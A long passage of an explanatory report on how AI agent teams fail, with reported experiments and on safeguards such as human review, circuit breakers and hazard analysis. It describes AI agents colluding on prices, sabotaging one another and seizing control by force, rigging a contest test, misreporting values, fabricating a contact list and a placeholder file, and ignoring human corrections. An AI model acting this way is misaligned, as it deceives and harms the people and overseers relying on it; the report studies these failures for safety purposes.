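Seven models from different developers graded the consulting proposals. Their instructions for grading ethics came from the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. Their instructions for grading business effectiveness favoured proposals that kept to the client's problem over ones that switched to a "more generic or ethical problem". An agent that offered an ethical alternative would therefore tend to lose business points, so part of the teams' advantage in effectiveness came from the scoring rules.

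The ethics scores do not have this problem, but single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned the highest ethics score. Single agents led by 2.92 points on the original scale from 1 to 7. After Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the lead was 2.27 points, or 78 percent as large. The adjusted comparison could still favour single agents, because if they refused mostly in the worst scenarios, more of their remaining proposals would come from milder ones.

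The researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing whether an agent or a team had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the model graders gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The gap therefore does not come only from using models as graders, although it was somewhat larger in their ratings. The raters were not ethics experts, and only one person rated each proposal, so the results cannot show how much people would disagree about a particular case.

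The software results didn't need such grading because the researchers counted views and misinformation for the news system, and costs and missed cases for the sepsis system. In these two tasks, teams also did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one.

### Narrow tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how teams divided their work. An agent that prepared financial projections or searched the web often did so without considering the whole proposal. A single agent had to consider everything together and almost always discussed the ethics.

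One news team shows how far this can go. Its documentation stated that the system should minimise misinformation, but another agent wrote code that ranked articles by

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

Take two articles with a confidence of 0.8. If one has a misinformation score of 0.9 and the other 0.1, they receive 0.87 and 0.31, so the worse article ranks higher. The single agent on the same task instead used

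engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

If engagement were set to 1 for both, the same two articles would receive 0.37 and 0.93. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the team's top 50 recommendations and 20 percent of the single agent's. Both failed to meet the 5 percent limit, but the team attracted 4.1 million views and the single agent 2.7 million.

The ranking code did the opposite of what the system's documentation required, and correcting one formula in it would have prevented most of the harm. Under the three questions, this case counts as a faulty component. The division of work among the agents helps explain why none of them noticed the fault.

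The other proposed cause is that agents ignored objections. Consulting agents that raised ethical concerns sometimes got no reply, and colleagues stopped emailing agents that refused to take part. A refusal therefore removed the objector and left the project running. Suppose each agent refuses 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the willing ones carry on. A single agent will produce a proposal 40 percent of the time, but in a group of five, at least one will be willing 92 percent of the time:

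1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

The real effect is probably smaller, because copies of one model tend to refuse the same requests. Agents that objected but stayed also weakened their own objections, for example by adding compliance advice to an unethical plan.

These explanations come from reading the agents' messages. Shen and colleagues did not test them by making agents answer objections or by giving every agent the full task. In a comparison of 90 consulting teams with varied structures, they found that changing who reported to whom had little effect, but teams produced less ethical proposals when more of their agents had been told to ignore ethics. What each agent is told may therefore matter more than how the team is organised.

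There is little evidence on whether adding reviewers helps. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one case, an agent designed an evaluation method that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague did so, despite having written a more balanced method. Shen and colleagues state in their introduction that review-based fixes do not close the gap, but they report no experiment or figures to support this. They leave monitoring agents and organisation-wide limits to future research.

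### A newer model narrows the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 after testing it for safe behaviour as an agent. Teams still scored lower on ethics than single agents, but on the 0-to-1 scale the gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In news recommendation, single agents and teams both improved by about the same amount, so the gap stayed at about 0.14. Teams also still produced a few very unethical proposals in two consulting scenarios, which the averages don't show.

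The researchers suspect that Anthropic added safety training, but they do not know what changed between the two models. The results show that a large gap is not inevitable when agents work together.

OpenAI's models did not show the gap in consulting, but the reasons are not reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams were less effective than single agents. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had a gap similar to Opus 4.1's.

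### Weak models or poor workflows

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues favoured the view that agents fail together because of the workflow rather than because the models are weak. If so, companies will have to reorganise the work rather than rely on better models. *The Six Sigma Agent* quotes their conclusion that better models would be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy" of failures.

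According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, that taxonomy sorts 1,642 records from seven frameworks for building agent teams into 14 types of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three broader groups. Design issues include agents that break their role's instructions or do not know when to stop. Coordination failures include ignoring another agent's message, and verification failures include accepting a result without an adequate check. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares in a set of more than 200 records as 42 percent for design issues, 37 percent for coordination failures and 21 percent for verification failures.

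The categories describe what happened but don't establish why. An agent may ignore a message because its model is weak or because the workflow buried the message among hundreds of others. Many of the records also come from older models. Ma and colleagues sampled 100 records, 51 of which used GPT-4o.

They had an AI auditor search the sample for interaction failures, and it reported one in 29 records. In a programming task, one agent could not run a test and passed on the output it expected. The agent in charge mistook this prediction for a real result and declared the program verified. This is the same kind of mistake as treating a manager's opinion as an approved discount, and it arose in a task nobody had designed to provoke it.

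Other research supports the idea that different workflows produce different failures. In case studies from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that criticised one another's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view, while agents working in sequence failed to check the evidence they received. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a shared workspace. When agents keep their information private, some of the failures Cemri and colleagues found cannot occur, but new ones appear. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has a skill it needs.

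The best evidence on this question comes from experiments that change either the model or the workflow and keep the other the same. In the contract workplace, Ma and colleagues removed the deadline pressure from the agent that chose the reviewer. With the same ten models, contracts sent to the wrong reviewer fell from 23 of 30 to 6.

The choice of model also mattered, but no model was the safest in all five workplaces. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and smaller model, leaked restricted data in only one of nine runs, the best result of the ten models. But it also sent 21 of 24 contracts to the wrong reviewer, so its low leak rate may partly reflect incompetence. In one run, the human resources specialist returned only a fragment of text, but the assistant told the employee that the specialist had confirmed a colleague's move to another team.

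Dividing work can also make a team safer. *Artificial organisations* recommends separating agents' roles and having them challenge one another's work, so that reliability does not depend on every agent being aligned. In the repaired outage workplace, for example, the evidence checker never saw the vice-president's claim. But in the news team, the agent that wrote the evaluation code received no instructions about misinformation. Keeping a biased claim from a checker can improve the result, but an agent also needs to know the goals its work is meant to serve.

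## Experiments with AI agents that share an environment

AI agents can also harm one another's work when they have separate jobs and share only a server, a market or a discussion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none, as in a war or an overfished lake. *Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, as when sellers keep prices high together.

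Agents that each work well alone can fail to coordinate. In a driving simulation run by Hammond and colleagues, one model had learned to move right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to move left, as in India. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Retraining either model would have solved the problem, although neither was faulty.

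### Too many requests

In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. At that rate, about 22 programs could make 2.4 million requests in an hour.

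*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case outside the laboratory, in which AI companies' web crawlers took some small code-hosting sites offline while competing to download training data.

A simpler experiment shows why restraint does not pay. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. Each agent could request between 2 and 8 units per round. If the total, T, was above 20, each agent received

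request × (20 ÷ T)²

If all five agents request 4 units, each receives 4. If one requests 8 and the others stay at 4, it receives 5.6 and the others receive 2.8 each. Each agent therefore gains by requesting more, but if all of them request 8, each receives 2 and half the server's capacity is wasted. If one agent then returns to 4 while the others stay at 8, it receives only 1.2.

The researchers told the agents to put their own work first, to put the server's limit first, or to pursue both without a stated priority. The agents wasted less capacity when told to put the limit first or to pursue both, but they wasted some under every instruction. The researchers ran only five rounds with each instruction, so the differences in waste are uncertain.

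These are conflicts over a shared limit, like the cap on customer credits. One agent asking for less could not have prevented the server overload, because four requests for 8 units each already exceed the server's capacity. The server could have prevented it by refusing any request above 4 units.

### Hundreds of agents and selfish users

Willis and colleagues tested much larger groups. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for games in which individual and group interests clash. They asked for a selfish strategy in half the requests and one that served the group in the other half. The model described its strategy in words, then turned it into a program, so running hundreds of players at once took little compute. The programs played 20 rounds, could not communicate, and received only the number of players who had cooperated.

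In the public goods game, each player either keeps one point or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2 points, and if nobody does, each gets 1. But a contributor gets back only 2/n of their own point in a group of n, which is 0.5 points in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64.

In the second game, the group gets a benefit only if at least half its members contribute. In the third, players harvest a resource that grows back unless they take too much.

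The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher scores. Welfare in the table is the players' total score, where 0 percent is the worst possible result and 100 percent the best:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Unselfish users, groups of 4 | Unselfish users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
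| Shared threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some of them contain only unselfish players, who then do well and attract imitators. If half of all players are unselfish, a group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely unselfish, while a group of 64 has a chance of about 1 in 18 quintillion.

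In the shared resource game, groups of 64 that used only Gemini's unselfish strategies still reached just 50 percent of the best possible welfare, so selfish users were not the only cause of low welfare.

This is a clear case of harm among agents that do what their users ask, but it depends on what the simulation leaves out. Players could not build a reputation or make agreements, and users cared only about their scores. The exact results changed with how strongly users favoured success when choosing whom to copy, although large groups remained riskier.

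### When matching prices is collusion

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, each aiming to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the second is harder to judge. Competing sellers with equal costs may also end up with identical prices, because each undercuts the others until there is almost no profit left. Distinguishing collusion from competition depends on how far the matching price stays above cost, and Anthropic doesn't give that figure.

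Huang and colleagues had three AI sellers, each with a cost of 10, compete for ten rounds, with the lowest price winning each sale. The sellers could message one another, but their instructions did not mention coordination. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or above. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the sellers were also told to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they were given a patient personality as well. Five runs per group are too few to show that the personality mattered. If it made no difference, the three collusive runs in the last two groups would all fall in the same group about one time in six.

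High prices can last without an agreement. If all three sellers charge 15, they share a profit of 5 per round, so each earns about 16.7 over ten rounds. A seller that cuts its price to 14 in the first round earns 4 in that round, but then earns nothing if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. Undercutting is safe only in the last round, when the others have no later round in which to respond. One seller that always undercut the others would end the high prices, but its owner has no reason to want that.

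Evidence also comes from a real market. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. The software was much simpler than today's AI agents.

Agents can also cooperate against a rival. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents A, B and C each needed ten hours on one processor, but only 20 hours were available at a low price. An agent that finished the first stage of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, and C often did the same for A. When moving another agent cost nothing, A and C tended to finish their jobs and B could not.

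Following the queue's normal order would arguably have been worse. All three agents would have finished the six-hour first stage after 18 hours, but too little cheap time would have been left for the four-hour second stage, and none of them could have paid the full price. The alliance therefore completed two jobs instead of none, but it deprived B of even the $500 reward for finishing the first stage.

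### Facts that only one member knows

Agents with a common goal can fail because each knows something the others do not. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. For example, all four agents might know the same three facts in favour of candidate A, while each knows a different one of four facts in favour of candidate B. Each agent would then see more facts for A, although the group as a whole has more for B.

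The agents discussed the choice and voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 percent of the time, and groups of its other models between 17 and 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Most groups did worse than a coin toss because the shared facts favored the worse option and discussion did not correct for this.

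Telling agents to give more weight to a lone report would be a risky solution, because it would improve their performance in the first experiment but worsen it in a related one. In that experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent.

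### Fifty agents and a majority

A majority can also keep a group at an opinion its members would not normally choose. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, 50 copies of one model each hold one of two opinions. At each step, the researchers pick one agent at random, show it the other 49 opinions and ask which it supports. The agents give no reasons and remember nothing.

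Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so that m is 0 in an evenly split group. The chance that an agent chooses the first opinion is

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number h measures the model's own leaning towards the first opinion, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60 percent of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents hold the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the chance falls to 6 percent. That is less than the 10 percent who hold the first opinion, so their share shrinks further. The group settles with about 48 agents holding the second opinion, despite the model's bias toward the first.

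If h is 0.4, the chance is 17 percent. The first opinion then gains supporters until almost everyone holds it. A majority opposed to the model's leaning can last only if β is above 1 and h is below a limit, about 0.27 when β is 2.

This explains why two models behaved differently when choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Evenly split groups of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, always moved towards self-identification, but when 45 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, almost every group settled on it. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, moved towards self-identification from every starting point. Smaller models generally had a lower β, so the majority influenced them less. Gemma also returned to its default when choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels, because its own leaning was strong enough to outweigh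 the majority.

By this formula, a majority could trap Gemma on more than 60 of the 100 pairs of opinions tested, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on about 30. To check the formula, the researchers started groups with a large majority against the model's leaning. The formula correctly separated the groups that stayed with that majority from those that recovered.

"Misaligned" in this study means only that a group departed from its default, and some of the choices were harmless, such as pizza or pasta. The researchers created the initial majorities themselves, so the experiment shows how a mistake can last rather than how it begins. Someone could start one deliberately. When the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their choice to a group of 50 Gemma agents, the group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 left.

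The agents in this study could not argue, so none could persuade the others with evidence. Huang and colleagues let agents discuss whether a false news story was true, and a summarising agent accepted it as true in 6 of 10 runs. The researchers attribute this to majority pressure, but in four of those six runs more agents had called the story false than true. The popularity of the story's sources, which the agents also discussed, may be a better explanation.

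### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model shared a server, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

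A run ended by force if one agent shut out the other two, and in a truce if all three agreed to a solution. In some runs, two of the three agents gave up.

| Model | How the 120 runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce |

Agents that reached a truce had sometimes behaved badly beforehand. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

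A truce did not guarantee that the users got what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their instructions. One agent had privately looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

Each instruction was reasonable on its own, but together they conflicted, and no agent could have satisfied all three. The conflict did not have to lead to sabotage, because any of the agents could have stopped and asked a person which language to use.

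### Following instructions and misbehaving

The selfish agents in Willis and colleagues' games did what their users wanted, and everyone ended up worse off. Making the agents more obedient would not have helped. To avoid this outcome, they would have needed either enforceable limits or permission to put the group ahead of their users.

Other harm starts with an agent that is already misbehaving. Huang and colleagues simulated two drones exploring a map, one of which had to tell the other about possible targets. That drone misreported the value of some targets in all eight runs, and on average it misreported 56 percent of them. Its instructions put the team's score first and its own second, which gave it some reason to mislead its partner, but nobody had told it to lie. Making that one drone honest would have removed the harm. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*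 (2026) that the agent-group incidents that drew public attention in 2026 were largely of this kind, because the agents had probably begun to misbehave before they found one another.

The experiment with three languages falls between the two. The agents began by following legitimate instructions and misbehaved once those instructions conflicted. A test of one agent on an empty server would not have revealed this misbehavior.

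### Copies of one model and mixed populations

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many alternatives. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a software project, 18 of them gave their branch, a separate working copy of the code, the same name. That makes 153 pairs of agents with the same branch name, while picking at random from 1,000 names would produce fewer than one on average. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject.

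These agents shared a model, a starting time and nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and presumably will not all be Claude. But it still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

Using several models gives some protection. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures roughly how many independent members a debating team is worth. On three sets of test questions, even very large teams of one model were worth at most 1.2 to 1.7 members, while teams that mixed three families of models were worth at most 1.8 to 2.9. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), mixing models also restored some variety of ideas in groups led by an authority figure, but that comparison covered only five topics.

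Other experiments found little or no benefit from mixing models. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested mixed groups on hiring, peer review and programming, and found that different models shared the same blind spots. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents in mixed teams of two small models gave in to their peers about as often as agents in single-model teams. One mixed team correctly answered 33.7 percent of a set of hard mathematics questions, compared with 58.8 percent for a team using only the stronger model. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) measured how varied agents' writing remained late in long exchanges. Mixed groups scored 0.249, within the range of 0.219 to 0.405 for single-model groups, but there were only three mixed runs.

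Overlapping training data may explain part of this. The nine models in the conformity study tended to lean the same way on the same topics, especially models from the same family.

How well copies represent a mixed population therefore depends on the type of failure. Copies probably exaggerate coincidences such as the 18 identical branch names, since agents in real use will start at different times and with different tasks. But they can hide clashes between conventions, like the one between the American and Indian drivers. When incentives cause the harm, a mix of models may make little difference. The 512 simulated users started with models from all three companies and still ended up with poor results in large groups.

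The failure rates are even harder to apply to real systems. A real queue may block a program that requests access 30 times a second, and an engineer may notice three agents rewriting the same program long before four hours pass.

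## Evidence on safeguards for linked systems

In a real organisation, a person or an automatic limit may interrupt a failure that would continue unchecked in a simulation. This works only if a person or a measurement detects the problem in time and someone has the authority to stop the systems.

### Human review

Governments usually respond to the risks of automated decisions by having a person check the decisions. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this as the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to state legislation.

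*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by the policy scholar Ben Green, surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that staff be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful". All rest on the assumption that people can supervise an algorithm effectively, and Green concludes from earlier research that people mostly can't. He also argues that these policies can do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and cite the human reviewer as a safeguard. He would instead require agencies, before using an algorithm, to justify using it at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

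Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could neither identify nor improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, in which participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. Reviewers may therefore not defer more to algorithms than to people, but they could still miss a bad recommendation from either. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, when they had unusual reason to be careful.

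Walter recommends relying on human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Michigan's agency had no such proof, and more than two in five of its fraud findings with staff involvement later failed.

An organisation can get this evidence by planting errors. Suppose an office hides 50 known mistakes among a month's approvals, and its reviewers catch 20 of them, or 40 percent. If they also catch 80 real mistakes, the true total is probably about

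80 ÷ 0.4 = 200

so they have missed around 120. The estimate assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones. Reid and colleagues recommend such tests, and also suggest reworking some past cases with plenty of time, then comparing the answers with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

Workload matters more with AI agents because they can produce decisions faster than anyone can read them. If eight agents each propose one action a minute, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each proposal can check only 120 of the 480 made each hour. People under this pressure tend to trust the system and approve by reflex, and over time they can lose the skills to check it. Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum load per reviewer and slowing or pausing the agents when the queue exceeds it. Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents approve actions automatically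 more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agents more often. They may have learned when to step in, although more interruptions may not mean fewer missed errors.

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer cannot catch an error that doesn't show in the file. Under Robodebt, for example, a steady wage and six months of higher pay could give the same yearly total, and a reviewer who saw only that total needed the payslips to tell them apart.

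Sending only high-risk actions to a person saves time but has a similar weakness. In the customer credits experiment, no agent could pay more than $20 at once. If the company had asked a person to approve every payment above $20, that person would have received no cases, even as the total passed the $40 cap.

Human review is most useful when one component responds wrongly to another's signal, as long as the reviewer can check what the signal originally meant. It works poorly against a feedback loop that takes seconds, because people are too slow. AI reviewers would be fast enough, but they can introduce correlated failure. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

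### Circuit breakers in the stock market

A circuit breaker can stop a failure before anyone understands it, because it depends only on a measurement such as a price. The five-second pause at the bottom of the 2010 flash crash made circuit breakers popular with regulators. That June, US exchanges began halting trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. These halts came only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could trigger them.

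In April 2013, exchanges began replacing circuit breakers for individual shares with "limit up–limit down" rules, which block extreme trades before they happen. The rules set a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band extends 5 percent either way for most of the day. If the average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42, which rules out trades at a penny like those in the 2010 flash crash. If the cheapest offer to sell drops to $38 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes, and an auction then sets a new price.

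Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, used Nasdaq order records to study the trading halts introduced after May 2010. They found that halts tended to break a price trend and helped traders find a new price, but prices swung more afterwards and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. The rule also affected trading before a halt began, because traders changed their behaviour when they expected one.

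The hardest early test of the new rules came on August 24, 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling before US markets opened. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, a research note by Securities and Exchange Commission staff, reports 1,278 trading halts in 471 securities that day, or about 2.7 each. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

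Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. That morning many of the underlying shares opened late or stopped trading, so trading firms could not tell what a fund was worth. A halt could also leave them with only half of a trade completed. Many firms held back from arbitrage, and some funds fell much further than the shares they owned. One large S&P 500 fund dropped about 26 percent, while the index never fell much more than 5 percent.

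The bands could also slow the recovery, even though they were twice as wide just after the market opened. Suppose a fund has a 10 percent band and holdings worth $100 per share, but its price has collapsed to $80. Nobody may pay more than $88, although many buyers would. When the price rises to $88, trading stops for five minutes. If the fund reopens at $88, the new limit is $96.80, so trading must halt again before the price can return to $100.

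In this case, the trading halts were a safeguard that also contributed to the harm. Each halt followed the rule and could protect investors in that security, but it also removed a price that firms needed to value other assets. Exchanges later standardised their reopening auctions and let the permitted price range widen in steps until buyers and sellers could agree on a price.

### Circuit breakers for AI agents

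The simplest circuit breaker for AI agents limits what each one can do. Reid and colleagues suggest capping how often an agent acts, how often it uses a particular tool and how much it consumes in total. Such caps can contain one runaway agent but can't enforce a limit on the agents' combined use of a shared resource, so the breaker also has to measure that combined use.

A safeguard against feedback loops has to measure how closely the agents move together. Reid and colleagues give the example of agents that shop for insurance or electricity for households. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a huge number of agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price to cope, and all the agents leave for the next-cheapest company, where the same thing happens. A marketplace could count how many customers switch each minute and delay further switches when the number jumps. It could also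 respond in stages, first slowing the agents, then restricting them, and pausing everything only as a last resort.

Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the thresholds for shared resources secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. The stock market's thresholds for halting trading are public, so firms can plan for a halt but also have a reason to sell before one begins. Nobody has yet shown which approach works better for AI agents.

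Slow harms need a different measurement, because an automated check on size or speed would not have flagged a typical Robodebt demand. In Michigan, an agency could have stopped automatic fraud findings when judges upheld only 8 percent of those appealed, but appeals take months, and the agency would have accused thousands more people in the meantime. Within weeks, an agency can know what share of people have not replied to a letter. A sudden rise in that share is a good reason to stop treating silence as evidence, though it does not prove that the decisions are wrong.

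Designers must also decide what happens during a pause. Halting debt collection usually leaves people no worse off while staff investigate, but halting benefit payments can leave them unable to pay rent. When Waymo's taxis stopped and waited for help, they blocked traffic and delayed an ambulance.

A company can stop its own agents, provided that shutting down one agent also shuts down any helpers it started. In a shared marketplace, the operator can pause trading under rules that the participants have accepted. On the open internet, a failure can spread through tools, identity services and marketplaces run by different organisations, and none of them can halt it alone. Reid and colleagues found no body that coordinates a joint halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if halting a failure interrupted other people's business.

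Circuit breakers work best for shared limits and feedback loops, where the harm appears in a total or a trend. They help little when a misunderstood signal leads to decisions that look ordinary.

### Hazard analysis of a whole chain

Leveson's method, which Enbergs and colleagues applied to the Dutch tax office, starts from the harm and works backwards. The analysts state which losses they want to prevent and set constraints on the system to prevent them. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. For every action in the diagram, they ask when it would be unsafe. They then work out how each unsafe action could happen, including cases in which every component works.

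A benefits office might use four AI agents. One extracts income figures from documents, one matches them to claimants' records, one decides whether a claimant was overpaid, and one collects the money. To prevent people from losing money they do not owe, the office sets a constraint that the collecting agent must never take money without evidence of what the person actually earned in the months concerned.

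The method checks each action for four kinds of error. For collection, they might be:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Acting when it is unsafe | The agent collects a debt based on an estimate |
| Failing to act when needed | The agent does not refund a cancelled debt |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent collects before the deadline for a reply |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The agent keeps collecting after the person has repaid the debt |

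The analysts use one claimant, Maya, to explain how the first error could happen. Her employer's letter listed her "expected earnings" as $1,800 a month. The employer then cut her shifts, so she earned $900, which she reported correctly. Benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned.

1. The extracting agent records $1,800 with 98 percent confidence, meaning that it has almost certainly read the number correctly.
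2. The matching agent finds Maya's record, notes the $900 difference and passes it on with the confidence score.
3. The deciding agent has instructions to raise a debt when confidence in the income is above 95 percent. It calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × $900 = $450 a month.
4. The collecting agent deducts the debt from her next payment.

The unsafe handoff is between matching and deciding, where confidence that a number was read correctly is mistaken for confidence about what Maya earned. The Dutch debt collectors misunderstood the "1x1" box in much the same way.

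The analysts then consider who could notice the mistake. The extracting agent has the letter and could detect the word "expected", but it has no information on how the deciding agent will use the number. The deciding agent has the rule but not the letter. Maya knows what she earned, but may not hear of the debt until her payment shrinks. A caseworker who compared the letter with the debt calculation would see the mistake, but a manager who received a separate accuracy report for each agent would not.

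A test before launch could reveal this problem. The office would run all four agents on invented claimants whose true earnings it knows, with real payments switched off. Two of the files would be identical except that the letter in one says "earnings paid" and the letter in the other says "expected earnings". If both files produce a debt, the distinction has been lost somewhere in the chain. Testing the agents one at a time would miss this because each would pass.

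Reid and colleagues also recommend deliberately introducing faults at the handoffs, such as missing, late or contradictory messages. For example, the office could hold back Maya's reply for two days and check whether the collecting agent still takes her money.

To fix the handoff, the office could label every income figure as paid or expected, and have the payment system block collection unless it has actual earnings for each month. The block is probably more important, because in Ma and colleagues' experiments blocking excess credits worked and adding database fields did not.

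A system that passes the test could still be unsafe. If the office runs 300 varied cases without a wrong debt, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of wrong debts is below about 1 percent, assuming the cases resemble real ones. An office that handles 100,000 cases a year could still raise close to 1,000 wrong debts.

Some evidence suggests that the method finds problems others miss. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes a comparison run by the Electric Power Research Institute, in which specialists analysed a nuclear plant's design using different methods. The organisers did not tell them about an accident that had already happened with that design, and only the specialists using Leveson's method identified how it could occur. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the method's developers and does not show that finding more possible accidents prevents them.

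In principle, the analysis can cover all four patterns, because analysts can consider any interaction. It is strongest on misunderstood signals like the one in Maya's case. It can identify a feedback loop like the one created by the booksellers' multipliers, but analysts need calculations or simulations to learn whether the loop will grow. The analysis covers only what analysts choose to include, and in Enbergs's case they left out the Dutch recovery rule.

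### Tracing what agents did

Records of each handoff help people find failures that an analysis missed. *AI Village*, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, gives AI agents their own computers and a shared chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event there when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. According to Reid and colleagues, o3 asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

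A label showing who created the file and what source they used would have distinguished it from a genuine list. But the agents would still have had to check the label and act on it, and they had already ignored direct corrections from people.

To help investigators, Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent a separate identity, including copies of the same agent, and logging what each one received, inferred and passed on. Good records can solve the problem of a missing step or a decisive step that is hard to find, but not cases where many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm and no step was decisive. In the customer credits example, a complete log would show five permitted payments that together exceeded the cap, but no single payment that caused the whole overrun.

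### Controls lost between organisations

The framework that Reid and colleagues prepared at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, published in August 2026, sorts deployments by the rules that bind all the agents involved. An organisation loses more controls in each setting, in addition to those it lost in the one before:

| Setting | Who sets common rules | Controls lost |
|---|---|---|
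| One organisation | The organisation | None in principle |
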